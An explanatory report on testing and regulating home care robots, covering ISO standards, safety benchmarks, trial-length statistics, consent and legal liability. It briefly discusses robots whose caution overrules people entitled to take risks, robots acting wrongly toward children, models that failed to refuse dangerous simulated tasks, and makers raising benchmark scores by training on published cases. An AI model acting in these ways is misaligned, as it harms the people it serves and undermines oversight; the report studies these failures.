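ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on, covers professional as well as personal service robots. It drops the requirements for robots that carry people, expands those for wearable robots, and adds new ones on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. It still excludes toys and medical devices, but it applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so it would cover a household helper that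 is also advertised as a toy.

About one page of the draft, which is more than 120 pages long, covers autonomous decisions and actions. The draft also refers makers to older standards for figures such as how fast people move, with a footnote telling them to consider whether those figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". Each maker therefore has to decide whether a stopping distance that is safe for an adult is also safe for a child who runs at the robot.

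Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). He argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person change each other's behaviour, so it is not a fixed property of the machine. Suppose Joan steps back to let the robot through a narrow hallway, catches her heel on the rug and falls. The robot never touches her, so a collision test with a dummy would not reveal the danger.

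Lee accepts that the standard calls for makers to identify such hazards, but objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. He also asks whose way of walking counts as normal when engineers choose a safe speed, and notes that older adults are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

IEEE Spectrum printed no reply from the committee, but there are some good answers to Lee's criticism. ISO's companion report contains test methods, including pass and fail criteria, for many physical hazards, so the criticism applies only to hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other. It is also hard to set numerical limits for those hazards. If ISO set a single approach speed for all older people, the robot would be too slow for some and still frighten others, whereas a risk assessment lets the maker adapt to the user.

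A manufacturer that assesses its own robot's risks has an incentive to assume its customers are agile and patient. A standard could require a test without fixing one speed for everyone. For example, it could require the manufacturer to run the robot past a range of older volunteers in a cluttered hallway, count how often they stumble or step aside, and publish the counts. IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, lists a project by a working group on safety and trust in relationships between humans and robots, so work on this gap has at least begun.

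### Testing judgement with household hazards

Researchers mostly test a robot's judgement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with a rule for scoring the answers. The ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind are among the best known. In the first version, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes, a model receives a picture or a written scenario and answers a question about safety. Its score is the share of its yes-or-no answers that match human judgements. Some scenarios come from an American database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments.

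*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes how a language model turned real injury reports and a list of safety limits into new cases for the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Each case has a scene and several actions that a robot could take. One part of the benchmark covers injuries in text, and another covers them in generated video. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that the text questions are about how serious a risk is and what would follow from an action. A third part shows the model being tested an image and checks whether it obeys a physical limit, such as a maximum weight to lift.

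Other benchmarks make the model act. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, gives it 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them dangerous, and checks what it does as well as what it says. In the published results, even the most cautious system refused only about a tenth of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. IS-Bench, from 2025, also checks the order of the model's actions across 161 scenarios. A robot that cooks an egg but turns off the stove an hour later would fail, even though it did every required action.

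Two benchmarks with similar names test whether a model notices danger. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), the model explores a simulated home from a first-person view and reports the hazards it finds, which can include dangers to children. It has to decide where to look, unlike a model given a photograph of the hazard. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can spot unsafe actions by a household robot. A model that did this well could monitor the one controlling the robot, although both might miss the same dangers.

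Children and older people appear in some of these cases because they often get hurt at home. But emergency departments don't record harms other than injuries, such as a family locking a woman in, or a boy losing his birthday present because a robot misjudged a quarrel. A benchmark built from injury reports will therefore tend to reward caution, even when that means overruling someone who is entitled to take a risk.

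Few benchmarks test the choice to call a human. The closest is probably ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind (2026) introduced in July to test, roughly, how well a model manages safety steps and deals with what it doesn't know. A good score would not be enough to certify a robot, because the benchmark measures the model's choices, not whether the phone call gets through or the neighbour is at home. The benchmark for robotic health attendants described earlier is closer to care, but it consists of harmful instructions that the model should refuse, and Joan's robot will more often face harmless instructions that are hard to interpret.

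### What a benchmark for care could look like

A simple accuracy score would hide the most serious mistakes. If a human is needed in 5 of 100 cases, a model that never calls anyone still scores 95%. A model that always calls would get all five right but exhaust the family with 95 unnecessary calls.

Testers could reduce this problem by writing pairs of cases that look identical to a camera but differ in one fact. The invented pairs below use situations from earlier sections.

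| What the camera shows | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| A woman of 81 is climbing a stepladder | She has explained the risk and accepted it: offer to bring her phone | She is confused and thinks her late husband is in the loft: distract her and call the neighbour |
| A boy is shrieking underneath his brother | It is their usual game: keep watching | He has shouted the word that means stop: interrupt them and call their father |
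| A walking frame is in the way of the vacuum cleaner | Its owner has agreed to let the robot move it: move it and bring it back | Its owner hasn't agreed: clean around it |

The model would earn a point only if it got both cases in a pair right. A model that always calls a human would score nothing, and a model that never calls one could earn a point only for the walking frame pair. A model that guesses at random between two responses would get half the cases right but only a quarter of the pairs. The robot also has to learn the deciding fact from a conversation, from its notes or by asking a question, so some cases should leave the fact out and give credit for asking.

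The parents and older people whom the robot will serve should help decide which answers the benchmark counts as right. Where they disagree, the benchmark could accept more than one answer. Some cases should also be kept secret, because a maker that trains its model on published cases can raise the model's score without improving its judgement.

### What a trial of chores can show

Figure's trial in 30 homes, published in September 2026, is one of the broadest so far. The company had never used these homes for training, and its humanoids completed about 56% of their chores, such as stacking towels. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, told Gong that the result still needed independent verification and that the robots were clearly not reliable enough for a commercial product. But he thought it showed real progress in coping with unfamiliar places.

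An unfamiliar home is a much harder test for a robot than a laboratory kitchen. Some chores are part of care, because a robot that can't find a glass in an older person's cupboard can't bring them water to take with their medicine. However, a high score on chores would be weak evidence that the robot could look after that person.

Putting away towels is easier to test than care, because anyone can see whether a towel is in the right place, and a robot that drops one can try again. Care involves people who refuse, change their minds or need something the robot was not told about. Some of the worst failures are also hard to see, such as not making a call when it was needed. A robot could score 100% on a towel-folding test even if Ada swallowed her grandmother's tablets in the next room while it worked.

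Care also needs a much lower failure rate than housework. An owner might accept a robot that makes the bed properly on half of all mornings, but nobody would accept one that looks after a child and notices only half of all emergencies. Thirty homes are also too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if Figure's robots hurt nobody in those homes, about 1 home in 10 could have a feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a steep staircase or a glass door, because a sample of 30 would still have about a 4% chance of including no such home.

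### How many hours without an error are enough

The same reasoning shows how long a trial has to last. Suppose a robot makes serious errors at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it makes none in n hours is:

e^(−rn)

A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n hours without a serious error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours therefore requires about 30,000 hours without a serious error, which would mean running one robot continuously for nearly three and a half years.

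The table shows what different targets would require if each robot were active for ten hours a day. The last column applies the rate to 10,000 robots, about the number that 1X said it could build in its first year.

| Target: fewer than one serious error in | Clean hours needed | Homes needed for a 30-day trial | Errors among 10,000 robots at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 10 | 100 a day |
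| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 100 | 10 a day |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 every ten days |

At a rate of one error in 10,000 hours, each family would see an error about every 2.7 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the error is. It might be acceptable for a missed tablet that can wait until the afternoon, but not for a robot arm that closes on a child's neck.

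Published home studies are much smaller than this. In the reminder study by Xu and colleagues, eight families had the robot for about four days each, or around 320 hours in total at ten hours a day. Even if the robot made no serious errors in that time, this would only show that its rate of serious errors was below about one in 107 hours. The researchers wanted to know whether families liked the reminders, and four days was a sensible start for that.

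If the robot makes one serious error, the tester needs about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim, and after two errors about 63,000. Even a robot that is ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 30,000 hours. The maker should set the trial's length and define a serious error before testing starts, since it could otherwise stop the trial as soon as the results were favourable.

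The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent, which they often aren't. A robot that can't see glass doors will fail repeatedly, but only in homes that have them, so 30,000 hours in one home would be weak evidence about other homes. Even a trial in 100 homes would have a 37% chance of missing a dangerous feature that 1% of homes have.

Hours without an emergency can be just as misleading. If an emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, a trial of 30,000 hours contains only about 30 emergencies. A robot that handled all 30 correctly might still fail in nearly 10% of future emergencies. Its hourly failure rate would look excellent because most hours had no emergency, and that rate would no longer apply if the family moved the robot from a healthy adult's home to one with a toddler.

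Reviewers must also notice the robot's errors. If they catch only half, the robot needs to complete 60,000 hours in which they find none. Mistakes such as ignoring a frightened child or reporting a private remark cause no visible injury, so testers should interview the people involved as well as check the robot's logs.

### Why an update weakens the result

A trial tests one version of the robot. If the maker then replaces the model that interprets scenes, 30,000 hours without incident using the old model show how the new one will behave only to the extent that the two behave alike. They may differ in ways nobody intended. For example, Junca and Junca found that newer versions of Gemini Flash detected fewer falls than an older one.

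Robot makers often depend on general-purpose models that change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), for example, describes a robot model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A company that builds a care robot on another company's online model might not choose when that model changes, so it should insist on a fixed version and test each new version before switching to it.

Repeating the whole trial for every update is rarely practical. If updates came monthly, a company with 100 trial homes would finish retesting each version just as the next one arrived. A company with 10,000 robots in homes would collect 30,000 hours of use in less than a day, but it would be testing the new version on its customers.

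A maker can design the robot with separate parts so that some test results stay valid after an update. If a simple controller limits the arm's force regardless of the language model's output, the collision tests still apply when the maker updates the language model and leaves the controller unchanged. Tests of whom the robot calls and when are no longer valid, so the maker can rerun every stored case, including each error from earlier trials, and then release the update to a few closely supervised homes first. A new voice for bedtime stories needs much less testing than a new model that decides whether a child is choking.

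### A staged test plan

Researchers and companies have proposed many parts of a sensible testing plan, but not as a single sequence. ISO's companion report recommends using dummies in any test that could hurt someone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes software that continually searches for ways to make a robot's model fail. Huang Qingqiu, a founder of the Chinese robotics company Moqi, said in Gong's report that robots should enter homes last, after building up their abilities in hotels and apartments. Members of the public interviewed for *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve well-being, wanted robots to be tested extensively with a diverse range of people.

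The table combines these ideas with the supervision arrangements described earlier. Its limits are suggestions, and a maker should set the pass marks before each stage begins.

| Stage | What happens | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dummies | Testers crash the robot into dummies, unbalance it and cut its power and connection | Forces stay below limits set for a child and a frail adult, and the robot reaches its safe state |
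| 2. Stored cases | The model faces paired cases, simulated homes and deliberate attempts to mislead it, including conversations lasting hours | It passes on secret cases, and testers have examined each serious error |
| 3. Volunteers | Adults who can consent, including older adults, act out falls, refusals and quarrels in a laboratory home | No volunteer is hurt, and the robot asks and calls when it should |
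| 4. Silent trial | The robot stays still in staffed care settings and then in homes, and records what it would have done while humans provide the care | Its choices match those of experienced carers, or reviewers prefer the robot's |
| 5. Carer in the room | The robot may inform and remind, and a carer can stop it at once | It reaches the target number of clean hours across enough different homes |
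| 6. Carer elsewhere in the home | The robot may also call people, and gains other permissions one at a time | Results hold for each permission, each type of user and each software version |

In the silent trial, the robot can make thousands of mistakes without harming anyone. The trial would reveal most of the false alarms that laboratory tests miss, but it can't show how people respond to the robot. If the robot would have told Ben to let go of the fire engine, nobody learns whether he would have obeyed the robot or hit it.

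In stage 5, the carer's presence can make the robot look safer than it is. If she moves a pan before the robot knocks it over, she prevents an accident that would have counted against the robot. Testers should record every such intervention as an error by the robot, unless reviewers agree that no harm would have followed. A nervous carer may also make the robot look less safe than it is by stopping it when it was about to act correctly.

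The plan has no stage in which the robot is left in sole charge. Testers would have to build up the hours needed to show that a robot is safe alone with a small child in trials with an adult present, and the robot might depend on that adult in ways nobody had noticed. They could reduce this doubt by having the adult watch from the next room and step in only when necessary. They could never test the rarest and worst cases directly, because they may not start a real fire or let a child run towards a real car. Permission for a robot to restrain a child would be based mostly on tests with dummies, which don't bite, cry or wriggle free as a child might.

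Long testing also delays help for people who need it. While a maker tests its robot for two years, some people who could have used it will lie on the floor for hours after a fall. This is a good reason to move quickly with a robot that only reminds people and calls for help, and to let it skip tests for abilities it doesn't have, but a weaker reason to hurry with a robot that can lift a child.

### People who cannot consent to a trial

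The people these robots are meant to help often cannot consent to a trial. Ada is four, and Joan may understand a trial in the morning but not by the evening. If trials left such people out, the maker would know only how the robot behaves with healthy adults. The first real test with a child or a person with dementia would then happen after the sale, without a researcher watching or an ethics committee to stop it.

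It is better to include adults who can't consent only after the robot has passed every test that adults with capacity can take part in. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act allows research with an adult who can't consent only if an approved ethics body agrees, the research relates to the condition that affects her or its treatment, and researchers couldn't do it as effectively with people who can consent. The research must also either offer her a benefit that justifies the burden or add to knowledge about her condition at negligible risk to her.

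A test of how a robot talks to people with dementia at dusk could meet these conditions because healthy volunteers can't take their place, but a test of whether the robot bumps into furniture could not.

The researchers must also ask someone who cares about Joan what she would have wanted. Peter is the obvious choice, but the robot would save him a lot of driving, so he may be too ready to think his mother would like it. Her neighbour might give better advice. Joan could help by recording her wishes while she is well.

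If Joan shows during the trial that she objects, the researchers must normally stop, even if she signed a consent form earlier. They have to decide beforehand what counts as an objection, because she may cover the camera with a tea towel every afternoon without ever saying "I withdraw".

A parent can give permission for a child to take part, but researchers usually also ask for the child's own agreement, called assent. A boy of seven can understand that a robot will stay in his house for a week and that he may tell it to go away, but he is less able to understand that strangers may later watch the recordings. Researchers should therefore collect as little data as possible and let him delete a recording without explaining why. His friends need their own parents' permission before the robot records them.

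Before building a robot's software, researchers often control the robot secretly to see how people react to it. Adults can usually learn the truth afterwards and decide whether they mind. Joan may not remember the explanation and Ada may not understand it, so researchers should tell them both from the start that a person is helping to control the robot.

Families can also come to depend on a robot that the researchers will later remove. Brenda Marquis now leaves the house because Robbie is there, and one child in a week-long study called the robot a new best friend. Before the trial begins, researchers should tell the family when they will take the robot away, plan a proper goodbye for a child, and make sure someone else can cover the hours when an adult comes to rely on it.

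## Who is responsible in law

Even a robot that has passed every test will sometimes fail, and a court may then have to decide who pays for the harm. Suppose Ada, who is four, is at home with only her father and the robot. At 10:00 a remote operator connects, with the father's permission, and uses the robot to mop the kitchen. The operator leaves a chair against the worktop and disconnects at 10:20. At 10:30 the father goes out to the shops. Ada then climbs onto the chair, falls and hits her head. The robot's software wrongly classifies her as playing on the floor, so the robot calls nobody. Her father finds her 40 minutes later, and her doctors say that faster treatment would have spared her lasting damage.

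Four parties had some part in this: the robot's maker, the software company that supplies the online model for interpreting scenes, the contractor that employs the operator, and the father. Ada also suffered two separate harms. The chair helped cause her fall, and the robot's silence delayed treatment, which made the injury worse.

### What each party owed Ada

If the family lives in the European Union and the robot went on the market in 2027, the EU's new Product Liability Directive would apply, because it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Ada would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court considers how people can be expected to use the product and what its intended users need. If the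 very purpose of the product is to prevent harm, the court also considers any failure to do so.

The maker's advertising therefore matters. If the maker sold the robot as a babysitter that calls for help, the robot's failure to call counts heavily against the maker. If the maker sold it to do laundry and clean floors, the maker can argue that no buyer was entitled to expect it to recognise a head injury. A warning in the manual against leaving children alone with the robot would also help the maker, but it might not be enough if the maker could foresee that parents would ignore it. The maker can't use a contract to remove Ada's rights under the Directive.

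The maker could also argue that no detector catches every fall, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. This argument is more convincing if the maker has published results from thousands of hours of trials. Finally, it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence.

The software supplier is in a similar position, because the Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable too. The supplier's best defence is that the fault lay in the maker's design or instructions, such as the instruction that made Junca and Junca's monitor miss falls. Its defence would be weaker if it had changed the model without warning and the new version was worse at recognising injured children.

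Ada doesn't have to work out which company was at fault before she claims, because each liable company owes her the full compensation and they can divide the cost later. A court can order them to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and Ada shows that the defect or link is likely.

The contractor supplied a person's work, not a product, so Ada would probably have to prove carelessness under national law. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work. A careful operator who knew that a four-year-old lived there might have put the chair back. The contractor could answer that it had agreed only to clean a floor, that the father was at home when the operator left, and that he could see the chair. The contractor would find it harder to defend an operator who had heard him say he was going out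 and had said nothing. If the maker employed the operator itself, as 1X does, Ada could bring both claims against one company.

The father owed Ada ordinary parental care, and leaving a four-year-old alone may be a crime. He could argue that he relied on the maker's promise that the robot would call him. That excuse is stronger if the maker did promise this and he meant to be out for only five minutes. Under the Directive, his fault doesn't reduce the compensation the maker owes Ada, although the maker may be able to recover part of it from him under national law.

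### What EU safety law asks for before a sale

Liability law mostly helps Ada after the accident, while safety law is meant to prevent it. The EU changed an important part of its safety law this summer. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if one of the EU product laws listed in the Act requires an outside body to assess that product.

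The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, which means that a person can understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, but people using AI in their private lives are exempt. A parent therefore has no duty under the Act to watch the robot, even if its maker must provide the means to do so.

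The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery, the category that covers many robots, to a different list in the AI Act. It was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip, a French occupational-risk organisation, machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

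The matching requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits the rules for suppliers, which for other high-risk products require the supplier of a model and the maker of the product to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. A robot maker would have to negotiate such an agreement itself, even though a model that changes without notice could make its safety tests invalid.

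The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to reduce the risks of moving parts and to consider the psychological stress of working near a machine. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also let a supervisor receive warnings from it and stop it remotely. These rules mainly concern dangers that the machine creates, such as an arm hitting Ada, and apply less clearly to a machine that stands still while she lies injured.

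Detailed technical standards for AI in machinery may take time to arrive. Before the change became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers to assess risks against current standards and to limit their liability by taking account of the state of science and technology. For a care robot, the obvious standard to start with is ISO 13482.

A separate law, the new Toy Safety Regulation, covers toys. It requires makers to consider children's mental health as well as physical injury, which is relevant to the talking toys that PIRG tested, but it does not apply until August 2030.

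| EU law | What it adds for a care robot | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Makers and users may not exploit age or disability to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of carelessness, including for defective software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
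| Machinery Regulation | Protection against dangers from the machine | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Duties for systems such as those that recognise emotions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products | Duties for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, with matching rules for machinery | 2 August 2028 |
| Toy Safety Regulation | Wider safety assessment, including mental health | 1 August 2030 |

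The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers deliberate manipulation and designs that have the same effect. It could apply to a companion robot that frightened Joan into buying something that ruined her. A toy that begs a child to stay for ten more minutes probably doesn't cause enough harm to breach the ban. The ban is little use to Ada, because her robot didn't influence her behaviour.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act, shows that only a short list of articles applies to high-risk AI in machinery. The article that bans manipulation is not on the list. If the amended text is read literally, the ban would not cover the part of a robot that controls its safety. It would still cover a conversation program that isn't high-risk, where manipulation is most likely.

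### Home robots outside the high-risk duties

Many home robots will probably never count as high-risk under the product rules. The European Union now states that AI used only for assistance or convenience, and not for safety, is not a safety component. A tabletop companion that chats and plays music would therefore normally be exempt from the high-risk duties. So would many talking toys, because their chatbots don't control anything that protects the child. However, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety, so a regulator could treat a fall alarm as one even if its maker calls it a "convenience feature".

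The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that ensure safety and whose behaviour evolves. A mobile robot can also fall outside this requirement if its safety doesn't depend on machine learning. For example, a robot whose arm has a simple, fixed force limiter might not need the assessment, even if a language model decides where the arm goes. The limiter is good engineering, but it would not prevent the mistaken judgement that Ada was playing.

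Some chore robots may fall outside the Regulation, which excludes electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover. Lawyers could argue about whether a humanoid that folds laundry is an appliance. A robot sold as a medical device would often need outside assessment, and its maker would then have to meet all the high-risk duties for its AI. Makers of robots with the same hardware could therefore have very different duties, depending on whether they sell the robot to manage heart medicine or to fetch a glass of water.

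A robot can also become high-risk because of how it uses AI. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from a person's face, voice or other bodily data, so from December 2027 it would usually cover a robot that judges from Ada's face that she is sad. The Act does not count pain as an emotion, so this rule would not cover a robot that only tries to notice that she is hurt, although a mistake about pain could be far more dangerous.

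The Omnibus also exempts a high-risk model from the duties if its maker lawfully sells even one unit before they begin. The maker can then keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. So makers of toys and other products that remain directly under the AI Act have some reason to sell early and to describe later software updates as minor.

### China's rules on human-like companions

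The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules on relationships between people and machines that imitate them on 10 April 2026, according to Just Security, and the rules took effect on 15 July. An official from the administration told China Daily that human-like AI services were spreading in childcare and in companionship for older people. The rules encourage both uses, as long as they develop in an orderly way.

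The final text, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), bars providers from offering minors a virtual relative or partner, so a robot that told Ada it was her big sister would break the rules. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14. They must also have a mode for minors in which the guardian can receive safety alerts, see how the child uses the service, block characters and limit spending.

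For older users, providers must explain how to use the service safely, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), criticise the rules because they sort vulnerable people by a single standard, and propose considering their mental condition too. For example, Brian Marquis has dementia, but at 59 he is a year too young to count as an older person under China's general law on older people's rights.

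Providers must ask every user for their age and the name of a guardian or emergency contact. They must also identify safety risks in time. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. This could apply to Ada's accident, although the examples in the rules suggest that they are meant mainly for emotional crises. Because the provider can choose which contact to call, it can avoid calling a guardian who is the source of the danger, but the rules don't require it to.

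An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden arrival in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text still requires intervention but no longer mentions a human takeover. This may spare some users a shock, but a provider could now try to meet the duty with an automated response and a message to a contact who doesn't answer.

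The rules cover services to the Chinese public that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship, including by voice. They don't mention robots, but a companion robot that talks could fall within them, while a silent laundry robot would not. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, give children's companion toys as a typical example of AI that combines emotional interaction with a physical body. They advise companies to check a product against all the rules that apply to its features, including China's 2026 standards system for humanoid robots, which deals with hazards such as collisions. They say it is still unsettled who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm, and how much a robot should be allowed to decide when it provides care.

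The fines under these rules are small. If a provider endangers someone's life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The maximum is less than $30,000, about the price of one Stretch 4 robot. Other Chinese laws may impose heavier penalties, and an order to stop the service would probably matter more to a large company.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Ada's family would rely mainly on product liability law, which varies by state. They might argue that the robot had a defective design or that the maker failed to warn them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces most federal consumer product law. Companies must tell the commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and it can seek a recall. Makers of products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under must also have them tested by a laboratory the commission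 accepts. These tests mainly cover dangers such as lead and small parts, and a robot for the whole household might not count as a children's product.

Makers have sometimes argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. 段 and colleagues report that, in a Florida case about the companion app Character.AI, a federal court declined at an early stage to accept that this protection applied automatically. The court allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. It did not find the company liable, but its decision makes it harder for a robot maker to avoid a claim by saying that the robot only talked.

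California and New York have passed laws on AI companions. Both require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and California adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. A companion robot could fall within such a law if it maintains a human-like relationship with its user, but neither law was written for physical accidents, such as a child falling in the kitchen. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan contrasts these laws with an earlier draft of China's rules. She argues that the American laws let people choose their own relationship with a machine and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable from the start. This contrast fits an adult like Joan better than Ada, who can't choose for herself in either country.

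In Great Britain, Ada could use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving carelessness. The Act is based on an older EU law, written when software rarely controlled household products. A robot is clearly a product, but whether an online model counts as one is less clear, so her claim against the software supplier could be harder to win than in the EU.

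A July 2025 report from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, co-led by Massimiliano Zecca of Loughborough University, calls for rules written for care robots in British homes. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes the report's nine recommendations. They include safety standards for robots in homes, which the government would enforce through legislation and certification, and national guidance on when a robot needs human oversight. The report also proposes a dedicated regulator for service and assistive robots and a system for tracking safety problems over time.

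The same month, Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers broad powers to update product safety rules. Ministers could use these powers to introduce some of the recommended standards without a separate law on robots, but creating a new regulator would be a larger step.

### What caregivers want settled before an accident

People who work in care raise the same questions about blame. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. Each watched videos of robots that delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs and helped people walk. Participants rated all four favourably on the whole, and could also write about their ethical concerns.

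One participant imagined a malfunction that hurt a child and asked whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist in charge or the programmer would be liable. The participant wanted an answer before anyone used the robot. Another, writing about a robot that lifts patients, asked whether the nurse would be blamed. Americans raised accountability more often than participants in Mexico and Chile, who wrote more about relationships and adapting robots to local conditions. Participants in all three countries were wary of using robots with children.

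Many also insisted that humans should keep the final responsibility for decisions about a patient's health, but this could harm the people who asked for it. If a hospital always holds a nurse responsible but gives her 20 robots to watch, she may be blamed for mistakes she had no chance to prevent. The same could happen to Ada's father if a manufacturer names him as the supervisor in its terms but tells him in its advertisements that he can go out.

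The study can't show how common these worries are, because the written questions were optional and Londoño and colleagues looked for themes instead of estimating numbers. It was also about healthcare, where an employer, a rota and an incident procedure already exist. A family has none of these, so it has a greater need to know in advance who is responsible.

### Whether care needs rules of its own

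General product law handles Ada's accident fairly well, at least in the EU from December. It covers software, gives her access to evidence and lets her claim from a solvent company even if her father was also careless. It also doesn't need to define a care robot. Dong and Wang find the definitions in China's rules unclear, and any special law would give makers a reason to relabel their products. Regulators must also avoid making companies prove the same thing twice, which was one of the EU's reasons for moving machinery. Extra paperwork could delay a useful reminder robot for someone like Joan by years. People already owe duties to children and to adults who lack capacity, whether or not they use a robot.

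Product liability covers damage such as injury or lost property, but some of the worst failures in care cause neither. If a robot keeps an older woman indoors all winter, repeats what she told it in confidence or punishes a child for something he didn't do, the person harmed may have no claim under product law. Other laws may protect them, but somebody has to notice the problem and bring a case, which a four-year-old or a confused adult may be unable to do. Compensation also can't reverse lasting harm, such as brain damage in a child.

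Existing safety law concentrates on harm caused by a machine's actions, but a care robot can also cause serious harm by failing to act. A maker can meet every limit on force and temperature without showing that its robot calls the right person, or that anyone answers.

These gaps justify a few additional duties, but not necessarily a complete code for care robots. The duties should depend on what a robot does or what its maker promises, so that a company can't avoid them by calling its product a toy or an appliance. For example, if a maker offers a robot to watch a dependant, the law could require the maker to state whether the robot may have sole charge, publish how often it fails to call for help, and record who controlled it and when. Ada's father would then know before he went out that he couldn't leave her with the robot. If he went anyway, the record would at least show what the operator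 did with the chair.
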